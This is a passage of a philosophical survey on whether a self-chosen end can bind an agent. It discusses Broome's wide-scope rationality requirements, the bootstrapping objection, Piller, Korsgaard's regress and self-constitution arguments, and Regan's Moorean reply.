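An agent can always comply with the wide version by dropping the end, so that version never counts in favour of the end itself. It can still pass an "ought" from the end to the means. If the agent ought to intend the end, O(E), then O(E) and O(E → M) together imply O(M). An inspector with a duty to visit the stations might reason this way, but the woman cannot, because O(E) would need a source other than her decision, and by stipulation there is none.

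Broome accepts one more way to detach an "ought", which he uses to explain promises in a passage that Piller quotes. Morality always requires of everyone that, if they have promised to do something, they do it. Once someone has made a promise, she can't change the fact that she made it, so Broome concludes that morality requires her to keep it. An intention is different because she can normally give it up. But the rule has an awkward consequence when a person can't give up an end. If an addict cannot stop intending to get his drug, rationality seems to require him to intend the means. The same would apply to any end that human beings have by nature and cannot renounce.

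Raz argues that wide scope does not prevent bootstrapping if the requirement gives people reasons. In Broome's reconstruction, Raz supposes that the woman has a reason either to drop the tour or to buy the timetable. Buying the timetable is one way of conforming to that reason, so she has a reason to buy it, and her decision has created a reason. Raz infers that the requirement gives no reasons. Broome replies that a reason to do one of two things need not be a reason to do each. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. Eating the lunch in front of you would prevent the hunger, and so would killing yourself, but you have no reason at all to kill yourself. Similarly, someone may have a reason either to give up a foolish end or to take the means to it, yet no reason to take the means. The example persuades partly because lunch is so much the better option. Broome's point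 is less intuitive when the tour is harmless and the timetable is cheap.

Niko Kolodny, who denies that rationality is normative, suspects that the dispute over scope conceals a different disagreement. Broome's requirements concern a person's states of mind at a single time, and Kolodny argues that for such requirements the choice between wide and narrow scope hardly matters. The table supports this, since the woman breaks both rules in the second row and neither in any other row. The rules differ only in whether someone without the end satisfies the requirement or merely avoids violating it.

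Kolodny thinks that rational requirements govern the processes by which a person changes her attitudes. Scope could make a real difference here. If the woman notices that she intends to make the tour but not to buy a timetable, a wide-scope rule about processes lets her either give up the tour or form the intention to buy one, while a narrow-scope rule requires her to form that intention. It would be odd to reason "I do not intend to buy a timetable, so I shall not make the tour" when nothing stops her from buying one. But if she looks at the price again and decides that the tour is not worth it, she seems to do nothing wrong. A rule that forbade this would favour ends merely because people already have them, which is the fault that Broome wanted to avoid.

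### Whether anyone has a reason to be coherent

Broome first stated his wide-scope rule with the word "ought", which implied that people have reason to comply with it. In 2005 he called this careless. He now says that rationality *requires* certain combinations of attitudes, and he treats whether anyone has a reason to do what rationality requires as a separate question. Requirements can come from many sources. In *Is Rationality Normative?*, Broome (2007) observes that Catholicism requires people to abstain from meat on Fridays, so eating meat then is incorrect according to Catholicism. We can still ask whether anyone has a reason to abstain. Broome calls a requirement normative if it bears in this way on reasons or on what someone ought to do.

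Broome distinguishes three strengths of the claim that rationality is normative. On the strong version, if rationality requires something of you, you ought to do it because rationality requires it. On the medium version, the requirement is a reason that other reasons can outweigh, as they might if holding contradictory beliefs would somehow prevent a war. On the weak version, there is always some reason to do what rationality requires, whether or not the requirement is itself that reason. Broome looks for an argument that would establish even the weak version and finds none that succeeds.

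Many philosophers think that being rational consists in responding correctly to reasons. If so, there might be a reason behind every requirement of rationality. But suppose the fish on your plate contains salmonella and you have no evidence of this. You have a reason not to eat it, but you can eat it without being irrational. On a more cautious theory, rational people respond to the reasons they *believe* they have. Since they can be wrong about this, there may be no actual reason behind a requirement. On another theory, attitudes are themselves reasons. Your beliefs that it is raining and that rain will melt the snow are together a reason to believe that the snow will melt. Broome replies that this assumes what needs to be proved.

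He then asks whether coherence has good results. Sometimes it does not. A woman may believe that she ought not to sell her car when in fact she ought to. If she is rational, she will intend to keep it, and that intention will probably stop her from selling it. So good results cannot give us a reason to satisfy a requirement of rationality on every occasion.

Broome thinks it more plausible that people ought to have the rational *faculty*, the set of abilities and dispositions that causes them to satisfy many rational requirements, because no other psychologically possible faculty would do better at getting them to do, believe and hope for what they should. This ground for being rational depends on how the world works. It would be missing in what Broome calls a quirky world, where people who do whatever they feel like achieve most of what they ought to achieve and careful reasoners do not.

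In the actual world, a reason to have the faculty still does not give anyone a reason to satisfy a particular requirement. If you ought to take a drug for a serious disease, and it has the side effect of making you unsteady, you do not have a reason to be unsteady. One might argue instead that people ought to be *fully* rational, since full rationality logically includes satisfying every requirement. Broome doubts that they ought to be. Nobody can be fully rational, and if impossible ideals are allowed, a person who broke the requirement in cases like the car case would achieve more of what she ought to.

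We criticise people for incoherence, and Broome suggests how this could be fair even if they had no reason to be coherent. When the woman keeps her plan but will not buy the timetable, her failure is evidence that she lacks the rational faculty, or has less of it than she should. This explanation may justify the criticism, but it is about her general competence. We could make the same criticism if her project had been lighthouses, so the explanation gives her no reason to pursue stations in particular.

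Broome is agnostic about whether rationality gives reasons, though he is inclined to believe the medium version. He compares the case with morality, where it seems certain that a requirement is a reason but is notoriously difficult to explain why. Kolodny concludes that rationality gives no reasons. On his view, as Piller presents it, principles of coherence only appear to tell us what we ought to do. When it is good to follow them, facts outside our minds provide all the support for doing so.

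Others have tried to supply the missing argument. Bratman has since argued that coherence between ends and means is part of governing one's own life, and he assumes that people have reason to govern their own lives. Verbeek's objection to accounts of this kind, in *On the Normativity of Intentions*, is that we can imagine an agent who does not care about being an agent. Even if Bratman can answer this, the woman's reason to buy the timetable would depend on the value of self-government, which she did not create by deciding on the tour. Fernando Broncano and Jesús Vega argue that adjusting one's attitudes well, and not just by luck, is a valuable achievement in its own right. Broome (2015), in *Replies*, thinks they may be right, but asks why it is a greater achievement than accurately counting the blades of grass in a lawn. Someone who counts grass may also see her activity as valuable, but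 Broome thinks she would be wrong.

In more recent work, philosophers still disagree about whether rationality and reasons belong together. *The Normativity of Rationality*, an essay in *Mind* with the same title as Way's survey, describes two pressures to separate them. Some philosophers conclude from structural irrationality, the fault in a combination of attitudes, that rationality is about coherence. Many also hold that reasons are objective facts, which a person may be unable to know. Broome (2021), in *Rationality versus Normativity*, defends the separation by arguing that rationality depends only on a person's mind. Someone who intends to drink what is in her glass is equally rational whether it contains gin or petrol, as long as the difference does not register in her mind. But she has reason to do quite different things in the two cases.

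### Guidance without reasons

Shackel thinks Broome's repair removes too much. Broome wants to say that practical reasoning may require you to go sailing even though it is not true that you ought to go. Shackel asks what the requirement applies to. If it applies to sailing, then Broome has detached it from the rest of the conditional, which the wide-scope rule does not permit. If it applies only to the relation between your attitudes and sailing, it is unclear how it could guide you to go sailing. The woman at the ticket counter has the same difficulty, because she cannot work out from the rule whether to buy a timetable. Narrow-scope theories imply that she should buy it, but they also imply that the poisoner should buy cyanide.

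Shackel responds by distinguishing two kinds of normativity. Correctness belongs to the rules of chess and to social institutions, while directivity is the full-blooded kind that belongs to moral obligations. On this view, buying the timetable is rationally correct given her plan, but it does not follow that she ought to buy it in the directive sense. The poisoner's choice of cyanide is also correct, in the way that moving a bishop diagonally is correct.

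Broome has come to accept much of this. In his 2021 paper, he allows that any intention sets a standard of correctness, and that a person can follow such a standard without having a reason to. For example, a man may put on a tie every weekday because he was brought up to, tie it with care, and never wonder whether he has any reason to do it. But Broome reserves the word "normative" for reasons and for what one ought to do. He also rejects Shackel's view that if someone has true relevant beliefs and cares about the right things, rationality requires her to do something exactly when she ought to do it. Suppose morality requires you to intend acts of kindness, and you do. Broome argues that if anything then requires you to do a particular kind act, it must be morality and rationality together, since morality accounts for the intention.

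The disagreement between Broome and Shackel does not help show that the woman's decision to take the railway tour binds her. Both can agree that her decision creates a standard by which leaving the timetable on the counter is incorrect, but neither thinks it gives her a reason to buy the timetable. If every incorrect move counts as a mistake, her end binds her, but so does any rule she happens to follow. If only failing to do what one has reason to do counts as a mistake, we have not yet found anything in her decision that binds her.

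The wide-scope rule also does not stop the woman from changing her mind repeatedly. It compares her attitudes at one moment, so she could drop the tour on Monday, take it up again on Tuesday and drop it on Wednesday without ever being incoherent. Verbeek argues that such fickleness is a fault and that the wide-scope rule cannot explain why. The pressure to stay with a plan applies to a single intention, not a combination of attitudes, and other considerations can outweigh it, as they can outweigh a reason. Broome adds a separate requirement, Persistence of Intention. Roughly, you should not drop an intention without reconsidering it, unless something such as new information cancels it in the meantime. He admits that he is not confident in this formulation. Even if it is right, the woman may give up the tour as soon as she has reconsidered it, and we can still ask whether a self-imposed law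 that she can repeal so easily binds her at all.

### Whether the objection works

Piller argues that no repair is needed, because people give themselves reasons all the time. If we replace "intending" with "promising" in the objection, it becomes the claim that we cannot give ourselves a reason to do something just by promising to do it, which is clearly false. Piller explains that we create promises, but not the fact that promises are reasons. Someone who thinks that intentions are reasons can say the same about intentions, which answers the complaint that the reason would come from nothing. If this is right, the principle that decisions give reasons would hold before anyone decided anything. But it would not be a prior order of ends, because it would not favour stations over lighthouses, and so it would allow a self-chosen end to bind by itself.

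Broome can answer that we have independent grounds for thinking that promises bind. The other person relies on the promise and can hold the speaker to it, and the speaker cannot cancel it alone. A private decision has none of these features, and the principle that such decisions give reasons is itself in dispute. Piller does not claim to have established that principle, but he has shown that a decision could be the sort of thing that gives a reason, and that Broome needs to explain what is wrong with the results.

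The idea that deciding creates a reason seems plausible in some cases. Piller asks what, other than your decision, could make turning left more rational than turning right when you have no reason to prefer either. He thinks that if you hesitate to say "you have decided to turn left, so turn left", this is because you could still reconsider, but that at some point reconsidering would itself be irrational. In another of his examples, two people equally deserve a benefit that only one can have, so you toss a coin. You decide that heads means the first person, and the coin lands heads. You now have a strong reason to give her the benefit, though you had no earlier reason to assign heads to her rather than to the other person.

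The coin is weaker evidence than it seems, because you already had a reason to distribute the benefit fairly, and your decision only settled which fair procedure you would follow. At the fork in the road, you presumably already have a reason to take one of the roads, since you want to get somewhere and standing there wastes time. Some philosophers hold that commitments break ties between options that each already have enough in their favour. In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero offers a new version of the objection against both this view and the stronger view that intending an end always gives a reason to take the means. The railway tour has nothing in its favour before the decision, so the claim that deciding on it creates a reason depends on the stronger view.

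Other critics point out that the most persuasive examples involve defective intentions. The poisoner's intention is evil, Bratman's agent acts against his own judgment, and the man who decided on Paris has miscalculated. Perhaps these intentions give no reasons because of their defects, and sound intentions do give reasons. The critics add that when the man discovers his error, he acquires a reason to reopen the question. This can easily be stronger than the reason his intention gave him, and once he reopens the question, he no longer has the intention or its 2 points. If he never notices the error, the critics can say that his bad arithmetic is still a reason to reconsider. But they are reluctant to say this about every trivial slip, so in some close calls a slightly faulty decision still makes the worse option the right one. Broome finds this unacceptable and his critics don't, but both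 sides have little more than intuition to support their view.

Piller agrees with Broome that an irrational intention cannot make it rational to carry it out, but he does not conclude that intentions are never reasons. He imagines himself believing, against all the evidence, that he is a better than average philosopher, and inferring that his luck with journals will change. The inference is fine, but the conclusion is unreasonable because he has no right to the premise. This shows only that unreasonable beliefs are not reasons for other beliefs; reasonable ones still could be. Intentions could likewise be reasons as long as they are "not normatively objectionable".

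This restriction deals with the poisoner and the man who miscalculated, but not obviously with the woman, whose decision is not evil, weak or mistaken. She is the person in Broome's seven steps, and if her intention passes Piller's test, her decision gives her a reason to buy the timetable. Whether it passes depends on what makes an intention acceptable, which Piller deliberately leaves open. If an intention is acceptable whenever it fits the agent's other attitudes, a consistent poisoner will pass. If it is acceptable only when the end is worth pursuing, the poisoner fails, but so does the woman, unless choosing an end can itself make it worth pursuing.

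## Whether choosing an end makes it valuable: Korsgaard and Regan

Korsgaard has argued since the 1980s that rationally choosing an end can make it worth pursuing. Philosophers call this the regress argument because it traces the goodness of what people choose back through a series of conditions to the people who choose it. If the argument works, the woman with the railway stations may have a reason to buy a timetable after all, because her decision has made the tour good. The American philosopher Donald Regan replies that nobody could choose well, or have a power of choice worth caring about, unless some ends were already better than others.

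### The regress of conditions

Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, restates the argument that she first gave in 1986. It has roughly five steps:

1. A rational person cannot decide to pursue an end unless she takes it to be good.
2. Most of her ends are things she happens to want, and such things are not valuable just in themselves. If they are good, something else must make them good.
3. What makes them good is that she has rationally chosen them.
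4. Her power of rational choice is therefore the condition of the goodness of her ends, and it does not depend on any further condition.
5. The unconditioned condition of all value must itself have unconditional value.

Suppose a man takes cello lessons. The lessons are good only if playing the cello is good. Korsgaard does not think playing is good in itself, so she looks for a condition that makes it good. His wanting to play does not make it good, because people also want things that are worthless or cruel. But he can step back from the want, ask whether to act on it, and decide. Korsgaard holds that this decision makes playing the cello good, and that his power to make it does not depend on any further condition. Kant calls the power to set ends through reason "humanity". One version of his categorical imperative, the Formula of Humanity, commands us to treat humanity in any person always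 as an end and never merely as a means.

Wallace's man who buys rum against his own judgment seems to refute the first step. In *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, Ridge (2005) protects the step by limiting it to rational choices and taking "good" to mean roughly "worth choosing". The step is then hard to deny, but it may no longer cover the woman's tour of the stations. If she never judged the tour worth choosing, her choice was not rational in this sense, and the argument gives the tour no value. If she did, she had nothing to base that judgment on.

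Most of the dispute is about the third step, which Ridge treats as an inference to the best explanation. The obvious rival explanation is that the man chose the cello because music is good and he could tell. Korsgaard thinks this explanation commits us to an untenable realism, on which goodness is an irreducible feature of the world. A realist would have to explain what such a feature is and how anyone detects it. Ridge quotes another Kantian, David Cummiskey, who adds that a law from outside the agent would not give the agent a reason to act.

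Ridge replies that one can reject the third step without being a realist. According to Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism, value judgments express attitudes and do not describe the world. A quasi-realist can still say that music is good whether or not anyone chooses it. He is then expressing a favourable attitude towards music that extends to situations where nobody chooses it. Ridge thinks the quasi-realist can even treat this attitude as a commitment of his own will, which should satisfy Cummiskey. If Ridge is right, rejecting realism is not enough to establish the Kantian explanation.

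Ridge also finds a conflict between the regress argument's premises and its conclusion. The argument assumes that nothing is valuable unless someone rationally values it, but concludes that humanity is valuable unconditionally, which should include situations in which nobody values it. Some arguments for God's existence have a similar problem, since they start from the premise that everything has a cause and conclude that something has no cause.

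Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant ever argued this way. On his reading, the relevant passage of the *Groundwork* only surveys the candidates for an objective end, and Kant does not think that conferring value on things is what makes people special. The regress argument could be sound even if Kant never gave it. But Timmermann also objects that Korsgaard blurs the line between moral and nonmoral goodness. That distinction matters in the stations example, because the woman's moral importance may explain why nobody should confine her, but it does not obviously explain why a tour of waiting rooms is worth making.

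### Whether a source of value must itself be valuable

For Korsgaard, to confer value on something is to give it a new status, much as a legislature can make a practice lawful without changing the practice. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* quotes her claim that the power of rational choice gives a person's needs and desires "the justifying force of reasons". The man's wish to play is only a fact about him until he decides, and then it justifies paying a teacher.

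Langton (2007), building on Korsgaard's earlier work, distinguishes how things have value from how people value them. A thing may have its value in itself or get it from another source, and people may value it for its own sake or for the sake of something else. A thing that gets its value from another source can still be valued for its own sake. The cellist, for example, may love music for its own sake even if its value comes from him. A self-chosen final end would need this combination, because its value would come from the person who chose it, yet she would pursue it for itself.

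But the fact that something gives value to other things does not show that it has value itself. Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, quotes Langton's remark that "chicken manure can produce good roses". Hills, in *Rational Nature as the Source of Value* (2011), defends the Kantian position but grants that it is not obvious what it is to be a source of value, or whether rational nature could be one. A defender might say that manure merely causes roses to grow, whereas a rational chooser settles that something is good, as a judge settles a case. Langton also has an example in which value is settled in this way. If gods made things good by loving them, and concluded that they themselves were therefore good, we would not find their reasoning very persuasive.

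The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, whom Erkan also discusses, traces the mistake to confusing what people do when they value something with what makes it good. When people value something, they may well be endorsing it on reflection. The cellist can accept that his valuing of music consists in reflective endorsement and still think that music is good because of how it sounds. Holding both views does not commit him to thinking that his capacity for endorsement is valuable.

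Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, had tested a similar inference by Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value her own freedom and well-being. Regan imagines Joan, who wants to be dead and must act to bring this about. She can act only while she is alive. But if she died, she would already have what she wants, so she need not value being alive even as a means. So people need not value every necessary condition of acting for their ends.

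Another of Regan's characters, Zeke, aims only to glorify the god Baal through rituals. If Baal cares only that certain bodies take up certain postures at certain times, Zeke will be content for the priests to move his body with electrodes in his brain. He might even prefer this, since a free worshipper may be weak-willed and skip a ritual. So he need not value his power to choose.

Korsgaard asks what makes an end good, whereas Gewirth asks what an agent needs in order to pursue it. Zeke is still a problem for her argument. He thinks the rituals are good because Baal commands them, not because he chose them. Korsgaard can answer that he is wrong about the source of their value, but then she is no longer drawing out what he already accepts in acting. She needs an independent argument that his explanation fails, and Ridge gives reasons to doubt that the usual argument against realism is enough.

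Langton discusses the opposite kind of case, that of Maria, who values neither herself nor anything else and wonders whether her life is worth living. By 1998, Korsgaard had come to think that the value of humanity, like all other value, results from "our own acts of conferring value" (quoted in Ridge). This seems to imply that if Maria and everyone else stopped valuing her, she would have no value. Erkan accepts this kind of implication and extends it to a whole society, holding that if nobody valued anything, there would be no values in the world.

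Korsgaard could reply that a rational agent cannot fail to value humanity, so its value never lapses. Ridge observes that the value would still depend on a condition, even one that always held, and Maria's case is evidence that it does not always hold. Langton suggests that value a person confers on herself could still be intrinsic, because it depends on a relation within her. This may resolve the apparent contradiction in calling conferred value intrinsic, but it does little for Maria, who does not confer value on herself.

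### A standing instead of a property

Korsgaard's 2021 paper changes the argument in response to such objections. She was at first inclined to treat the value of humanity as something like an intrinsic property that the argument reveals. She now explains value in terms of valuing, and takes the argument to show that people who value anything else must also value themselves. She no longer relies on the fifth step above, the general claim that the condition of all value must be valuable.

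In its place, she gives an account of valuing a person. We value poetry by reading it, writing it or harshly criticizing bad verse. We value people mainly by promoting their interests or respecting their choices. So if you treat your own interests as worth pursuing "for no further reason than that they are your interests", you already value yourself. On this account, valuing yourself consists in treating your interests as important. Langton's roses are no objection, because Korsgaard is not inferring the value of a source from the value of what it produces.

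The argument now depends on there being no further reason, which Regan would deny. If the cellist pursues music because he thinks it good, he has a further reason, and his pursuit does not show that he values himself in the way Korsgaard describes. A page of quotations titled *Donald Regan* quotes Regan looking for some deep intrinsic "worth" in himself that grounds the importance of what happens to him, and not finding it. He adds that he is not depressed and has ordinary self-esteem, and he thinks much of what goes on in his life has intrinsic value. He is therefore a better counterexample than Maria, whom a Kantian might describe as too ill to exercise her agency fully.

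Korsgaard also answers an older objection, that a person might value only her own humanity. She thinks humanity gives people a normative standing, like citizenship, rather than being a valuable property like intelligence, which a person could cherish in herself and be indifferent to in others. If I claim the right to vote because I am a citizen, I can't deny it to you when you are a citizen too. Each person is a legislator in what Kant calls the kingdom of ends, and casts a vote on what is to happen whenever she chooses. Forcing someone is therefore like taking away her vote, and deceiving her is like tampering with her ballot.

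Korsgaard has a further reason for preferring this view. The regress argument is meant to explain why we take our ends to be good. Having the standing to legislate would explain this, because legislators give things a new status. Having a valuable property would not, just as having a fine intellect does not make whatever one thinks about important.

The historian of philosophy Paul Guyer had objected to the earlier argument. He held that an agent who creates values from nothing has no evident reason to respect the values that others create, unless we have already built morality into our idea of a rational agent. The comparison with citizenship meets this objection if humanity is a shared standing. But a skeptic can accept that citizens must recognise one another's votes and still ask why making a choice should count as voting, since the cellist can sign up for lessons without thinking that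 he is legislating for anyone.

### Having nothing to choose by

In *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002), Regan argued that Kant was wrong to reject an independent good. His main objection is that if nothing has value until an agent chooses it, she has no basis for choosing one morally permissible end over another. Suppose the woman is still deciding between stations and lighthouses. She cannot ask which tour is better, because neither is good yet. She could ask which she would enjoy more, but the regress argument starts from the premise that wanting something does not make it good. A preference therefore gives her no reason to choose until she endorses it, and she has no ground for endorsing one preference over another. The value of her own power of choice does not help, because she would exercise that power whichever tour she picked. Moral rules would exclude some ends, such as robbing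 the passengers, but they permit both tours.

This example may understate the problem, because people who believe in independent value also sometimes have to pick between equally good options. The difference is clearer when the choice is between bringing up a child well and counting blades of grass. An agent who believes in independent value can say that bringing up the child is better and try to explain why. If all value comes from choosing, an agent who has not yet chosen seems to have no more reason to bring up the child than to count the grass.

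Regan concludes that a power of choice would not be worth much if there were no values for it to respond to. We value a physician's judgment because she tends to find the treatment that works, and we would think less of it if whatever she prescribed counted as the cure. Merely selecting an option is not enough for dignity, since a die can select one of six options. If the power of rational choice deserves respect, it is because the people who have it can recognise what is worth choosing. Its value then depends on the value of other things, which reverses the direction of Korsgaard's regress.

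Regan (2003), in *How to Be a Moorean*, explains more fully why agents need an independent standard. The title refers to G. E. Moore, who held in 1903 that goodness is a nonnatural property. Regan starts with a creature that has only drives. With some consciousness, it develops desires, and later desires about its desires. It may want a cigarette, want not to want one, and adjust the weaker desire to suit the stronger. Regan regards this creature as a very complex behavioural mechanism and not yet an agent. He agrees with Korsgaard that behaviour that results entirely from brute desires is not really the creature's own, and points out that higher-order desires are just as brute as the ones they regulate.

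To be an agent, the creature must be able to ask whether its highest-order desires, or all its desires taken together, are worth acting on. Regan calls this the desire-transcending question. He describes it as a natural extension of the questions the creature was already asking about particular desires, and also as a leap into the abyss, because any desire offered as an answer would itself be in question. An agent need not ask the question before every action, but once she has asked it, she cannot dismiss it and remain an agent. She needs a standard for her will that does not rest on her desires.

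A follower of Hume may say that we can ask this question without it having an answer. On this view, a person can notice that her desires fit together reasonably well and get on with her life. Regan would reply that she has taken her motivational system for granted and stopped regarding herself as more than a complicated machine. Whether this is so bad depends on how much weight we give the ordinary idea of agency, which Regan says he is only making explicit.

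Even if Regan is right about desire, the 2003 argument does not by itself favour Moore over Kant. Regan says that an agent needs the Good or some other concept that raises the same difficulties, and Kant's moral law also claims an authority that does not come from desire. Regan needs the objection that the agent would have no basis for choosing to show that a law of the agent's own reason is not enough.

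Moore's best-known argument does not settle the matter either. Moore observed that, whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, we can still ask whether the thing it describes is good. Regan takes Moore's point to be that this doubt persists when we attend to it. The woman can wonder whether the tour she has rationally chosen is good. But Ridge distinguishes the claim that "good" *means* "rationally chosen" from the claim that being rationally chosen *makes* things good. Moore's argument counts against the first claim, and a Kantian needs only the second.

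### Believing in the Good for practical purposes

Regan recommends that Moore's followers hold their belief in the Good "for practical purposes only", and he does not claim to have shown that the Good exists. He takes this approach from Kant, who distinguishes between the practical standpoint, from which we act, and the theoretical standpoint, from which we explain the world. From the practical standpoint, we cannot do without the Good, even if we have no place for it in a theory of what exists.

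Moore compared "good" with "yellow", which suggests that we detect goodness in things as we detect their colour. Korsgaard mocks realists for supposing that we notice normative entities "wafting by". Regan prefers to compare "good" with "true", since we don't perceive truth as we perceive colour. When we reflect on our experience, we come to think of our beliefs as subject to a standard beyond them. Similarly, when we ask what to do and criticise our own impulses, we come to think of our wills as subject to a standard beyond our inclinations.

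This makes it uncertain whether Regan's Good is a prior order of ends or something the agent posits. If it existed only because agents have to believe in it, Regan and Korsgaard would be closer than they appear. Both argue that people must hold a certain belief to see themselves as agents. For Korsgaard, the belief is that they have the standing to make things good. For Regan, it is that there is a standard by which they can choose well or badly. A skeptic can object to both that a belief may be false even if people can't see themselves as agents without it.

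Regan answers the charge that the Good is then a fairy tale by arguing that we should not call it one unless we are prepared to say the same of our agency. By 1942, Moore himself had conceded that moral claims might have no basis beyond our emotional commitments. Regan thinks Moore conceded too much and should have allowed only that the Good might not exist from the theoretical standpoint.

Unlike a self-chosen end, Regan's posit is also not something the agent decides to adopt or can withdraw when it becomes inconvenient. She has to think of it as prior to her choices, since a standard that changed with her decisions could not help her to make them. But a prior order of ends, as defined at the start, must settle which ends are worth having, and the bare belief that there is some standard does not settle whether friendship is better than counting grass. If the standard's content comes from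 her, Regan's objection to Korsgaard applies to him as well. If it does not, he needs to explain where it comes from and how she could learn it, which is the difficulty that made other philosophers reject Moore. So Regan's 2003 argument shows at most that agents must *think* of some ends as better before they choose. That is still a problem for someone who says that her choice alone made her end good, because she may be unable to believe this while she is choosing.

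### Natural interests and other replies

Korsgaard's revised argument can be used to reply to the charge that her agent has no basis for choosing. She separates two claims that a person makes in acting: that her choice, once made, is a law for herself and for others, and that her own good matters absolutely. The second claim guides her in choosing. As a legislator, she could confer value on anything, but Kant assumed that people mostly choose what is good from their own point of view, such as the satisfaction of their needs and the welfare of those they love.

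Korsgaard argues that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. Pigs love rooting around in straw, and she does not think a pig is missing anything by not reading poetry, whereas John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. She concludes that other animals, which also have a good of their own, are in one sense ends in themselves too. An agent whose good depends on its nature does not have to choose blindly. The cellist has an ear for music and enjoys playing, so he has a basis for preferring the cello to counting grass, although his enjoyment has no authority over him until he endorses it.

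Pendlebury defends a related position in *The Kantian's Desire*. Korsgaard often describes a reflective agent as backing up from her desires, and critics say that if desires lie outside reason in this way, they cannot bear on what she should do. Pendlebury answers that desires may originate outside reason and still matter in deliberation, because reason can give them that importance. This is more plausible than creating value from nothing, since the desires already have content that distinguishes one option from another.

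Regan anticipated appeals to what is good *for* someone. He grants that we can often describe in ordinary terms what benefits a person. But the description never includes the idea that we should aim at it, which is the idea that makes Moore's Good mysterious. The same objection applies to Theunissen, who holds in *The Value of Humanity* that human beings are valuable because they can be good for themselves, through their capacity to have final ends. The objection has less force against Korsgaard, because she agrees that nature does not determine what we should aim at. On her view, we supply the idea that we should aim at our own good when we take that good to matter.

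If this reply is right, choice alone does not make an end valuable. Korsgaard's agent avoids arbitrariness because, before she chooses, some things are already good for her by nature and others are not. These natural goods are not independent values of Moore's kind, but they do much of what a prior order of ends would do. Regan's objection still applies wherever they don't determine which end to choose.

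A Kantian could also accept independent values outright. Music might be good whatever anyone chooses, and the regress would instead concern why a particular person is right to give music so much importance in his life. The explanation might still end with the importance of the person whose life it is, so humanity would keep a special value. This version gives the agent something to respond to and avoids the objections to the third step by giving up the claim that choosing an end makes it good.

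Erkan tries to keep conferral by making it social. On this account, people endorse reasons that they expect to apply in similar circumstances, and others recognise and share those reasons, so values that began as personal become objective within a community. This explains how a practice such as chess or pilgrimage can come to have standards that no single participant made up. But Erkan also says that agents change their commitments in response to "the valuable features of the world", and that their autonomous abilities have an authority that does not derive from anything else. Regan could accept the first claim but would ask for an argument for the second. Wide agreement about an end also doesn't prove that it is worth pursuing, since a whole society could take up counting grass.

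### The tour as a vote

The woman who tours the stations had no prior interest in them, so none of the natural goods can explain why her tour would be valuable. If it is valuable, her choice must have conferred that value independently of her interests.

Korsgaard compares choosing with voting. A citizen's vote counts as much as anyone's even if she knows nothing about the candidate. If choosing is like voting, the tour can become good because the woman chose it, although she had no reason to choose it. The comparison also helps explain how we can accept the harmless traveller's intention but reject the poisoner's, a problem that Piller's account left open. The poisoner's choice does not stand because he uses his vote to take away someone else's, whereas the woman takes nothing from anyone. We can therefore accept her choice without supposing that stations had any merit before she made it.

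This is the most promising case so far for the view that her end binds her, but it has two difficulties. First, votes count because there are rules about who may vote, and no voter makes those rules by voting. The woman's standing to confer value would likewise have to exist before she used it. Like Piller's principle that decisions give reasons, this standing would not be an order of ends, but her decision would bind her only because she already had it. Second, the main evidence for the standing is that people treat their ends as good when nothing else makes them good. A realist can offer another explanation for friendship or music, but not for the stations. However, it is far from clear that the woman takes the tour to be good at all, since she may simply have decided to go.

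Korsgaard's own example of a long project is writing a book. The writer may drop the book only if she changes her mind about whether it is worth the effort, not merely because she doesn't feel like writing. Applied to the tour, this would mean that the woman ought to buy the timetable unless she comes to think the tour isn't worth making. But she never had grounds for thinking it was, so it is hard to distinguish changing her mind about its worth from merely not feeling like making it.

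## Whether an agent can make and keep its own law

Korsgaard has another account, on which a choice can bind without making its end good. On this account, someone who acts also makes herself the author of her action, and she can do so only by following a principle she regards as her own. If she drops her principles whenever something tempts her, there is less and less of a person to have acted. The woman with the railway stations might then be making a mistake when she keeps her plan but leaves the timetable on the counter, even if the tour has no merit, because she is failing to keep herself unified as an agent.

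### From an impulse to an act of one's own

Korsgaard's 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (published as a book in 1996), start from a difference between human beings and other animals. Other animals attend to the world, and their desires move them directly, but human beings can also attend to the desires themselves. A man who hears a noise in the woods may feel an impulse to run. Once he notices the impulse, he can ask whether it gives him a reason to run, and while he is asking, it does not simply move him. Korsgaard holds that a desire is a reason if he endorses it on reflection.

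He needs some principle to decide whether to endorse it. While he deliberates, it seems to him that he is something over and above his desires and chooses among them, rather than that the strongest desire simply wins. So he regards the principle on which he chooses as an expression of who he is. Korsgaard calls this conception of himself his practical identity, a description under which he values himself and finds his life worth living and his actions worth undertaking.

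Most people have a jumble of practical identities, such as friend, parent or member of a religion. Each identity gives a person reasons, and she is obligated not to do what it rules out. Korsgaard observes that we can tell a psychiatrist "A psychiatrist doesn't violate the confidence of her patients" without adding an "ought". A person's obligation not to do something is unconditional if doing it would destroy an identity she would rather die than lose.

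Korsgaard's later book, *Self-Constitution* (2009), explains how acting on a principle makes the act one's own. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, illustrates the idea with a country. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing its nuclear technology, only a private individual is making the demand. If the foreign minister demands the same thing, Canada is making the demand, because its constitution authorises the minister to speak for the whole country. Korsgaard thinks a person also needs a constitution, because without one a movement of her body might be the work of some force in her, and nothing would make it her own action.

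This sounds circular, since someone must already exist to adopt the principle. Chappell (2010), in a review of *Self-Constitution*, answers that Korsgaard means self-maintenance as much as self-creation. A giraffe keeps itself a giraffe by living as giraffes do, and people keep themselves agents in a similar way throughout their lives. Agency can also develop without a first principled act on a particular day, just as children learn to read gradually and we usually cannot say exactly when they became able to.

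Chappell also asks whether the theory makes every action self-regarding. The obvious reason to give to famine relief is to help the starving, and it would be odd to give in order to constitute oneself. Korsgaard can answer that the donor aims to help the starving, and that self-constitution is the form any such aim takes. This answer seems right, but if self-constitution is only the form of acting, it cannot supply the reason the woman lacks for choosing stations. Deciding on the tour doesn't give her a practical identity either, because she may value herself as a visitor of stations no more than she did before.

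### Why a choice might have to be general

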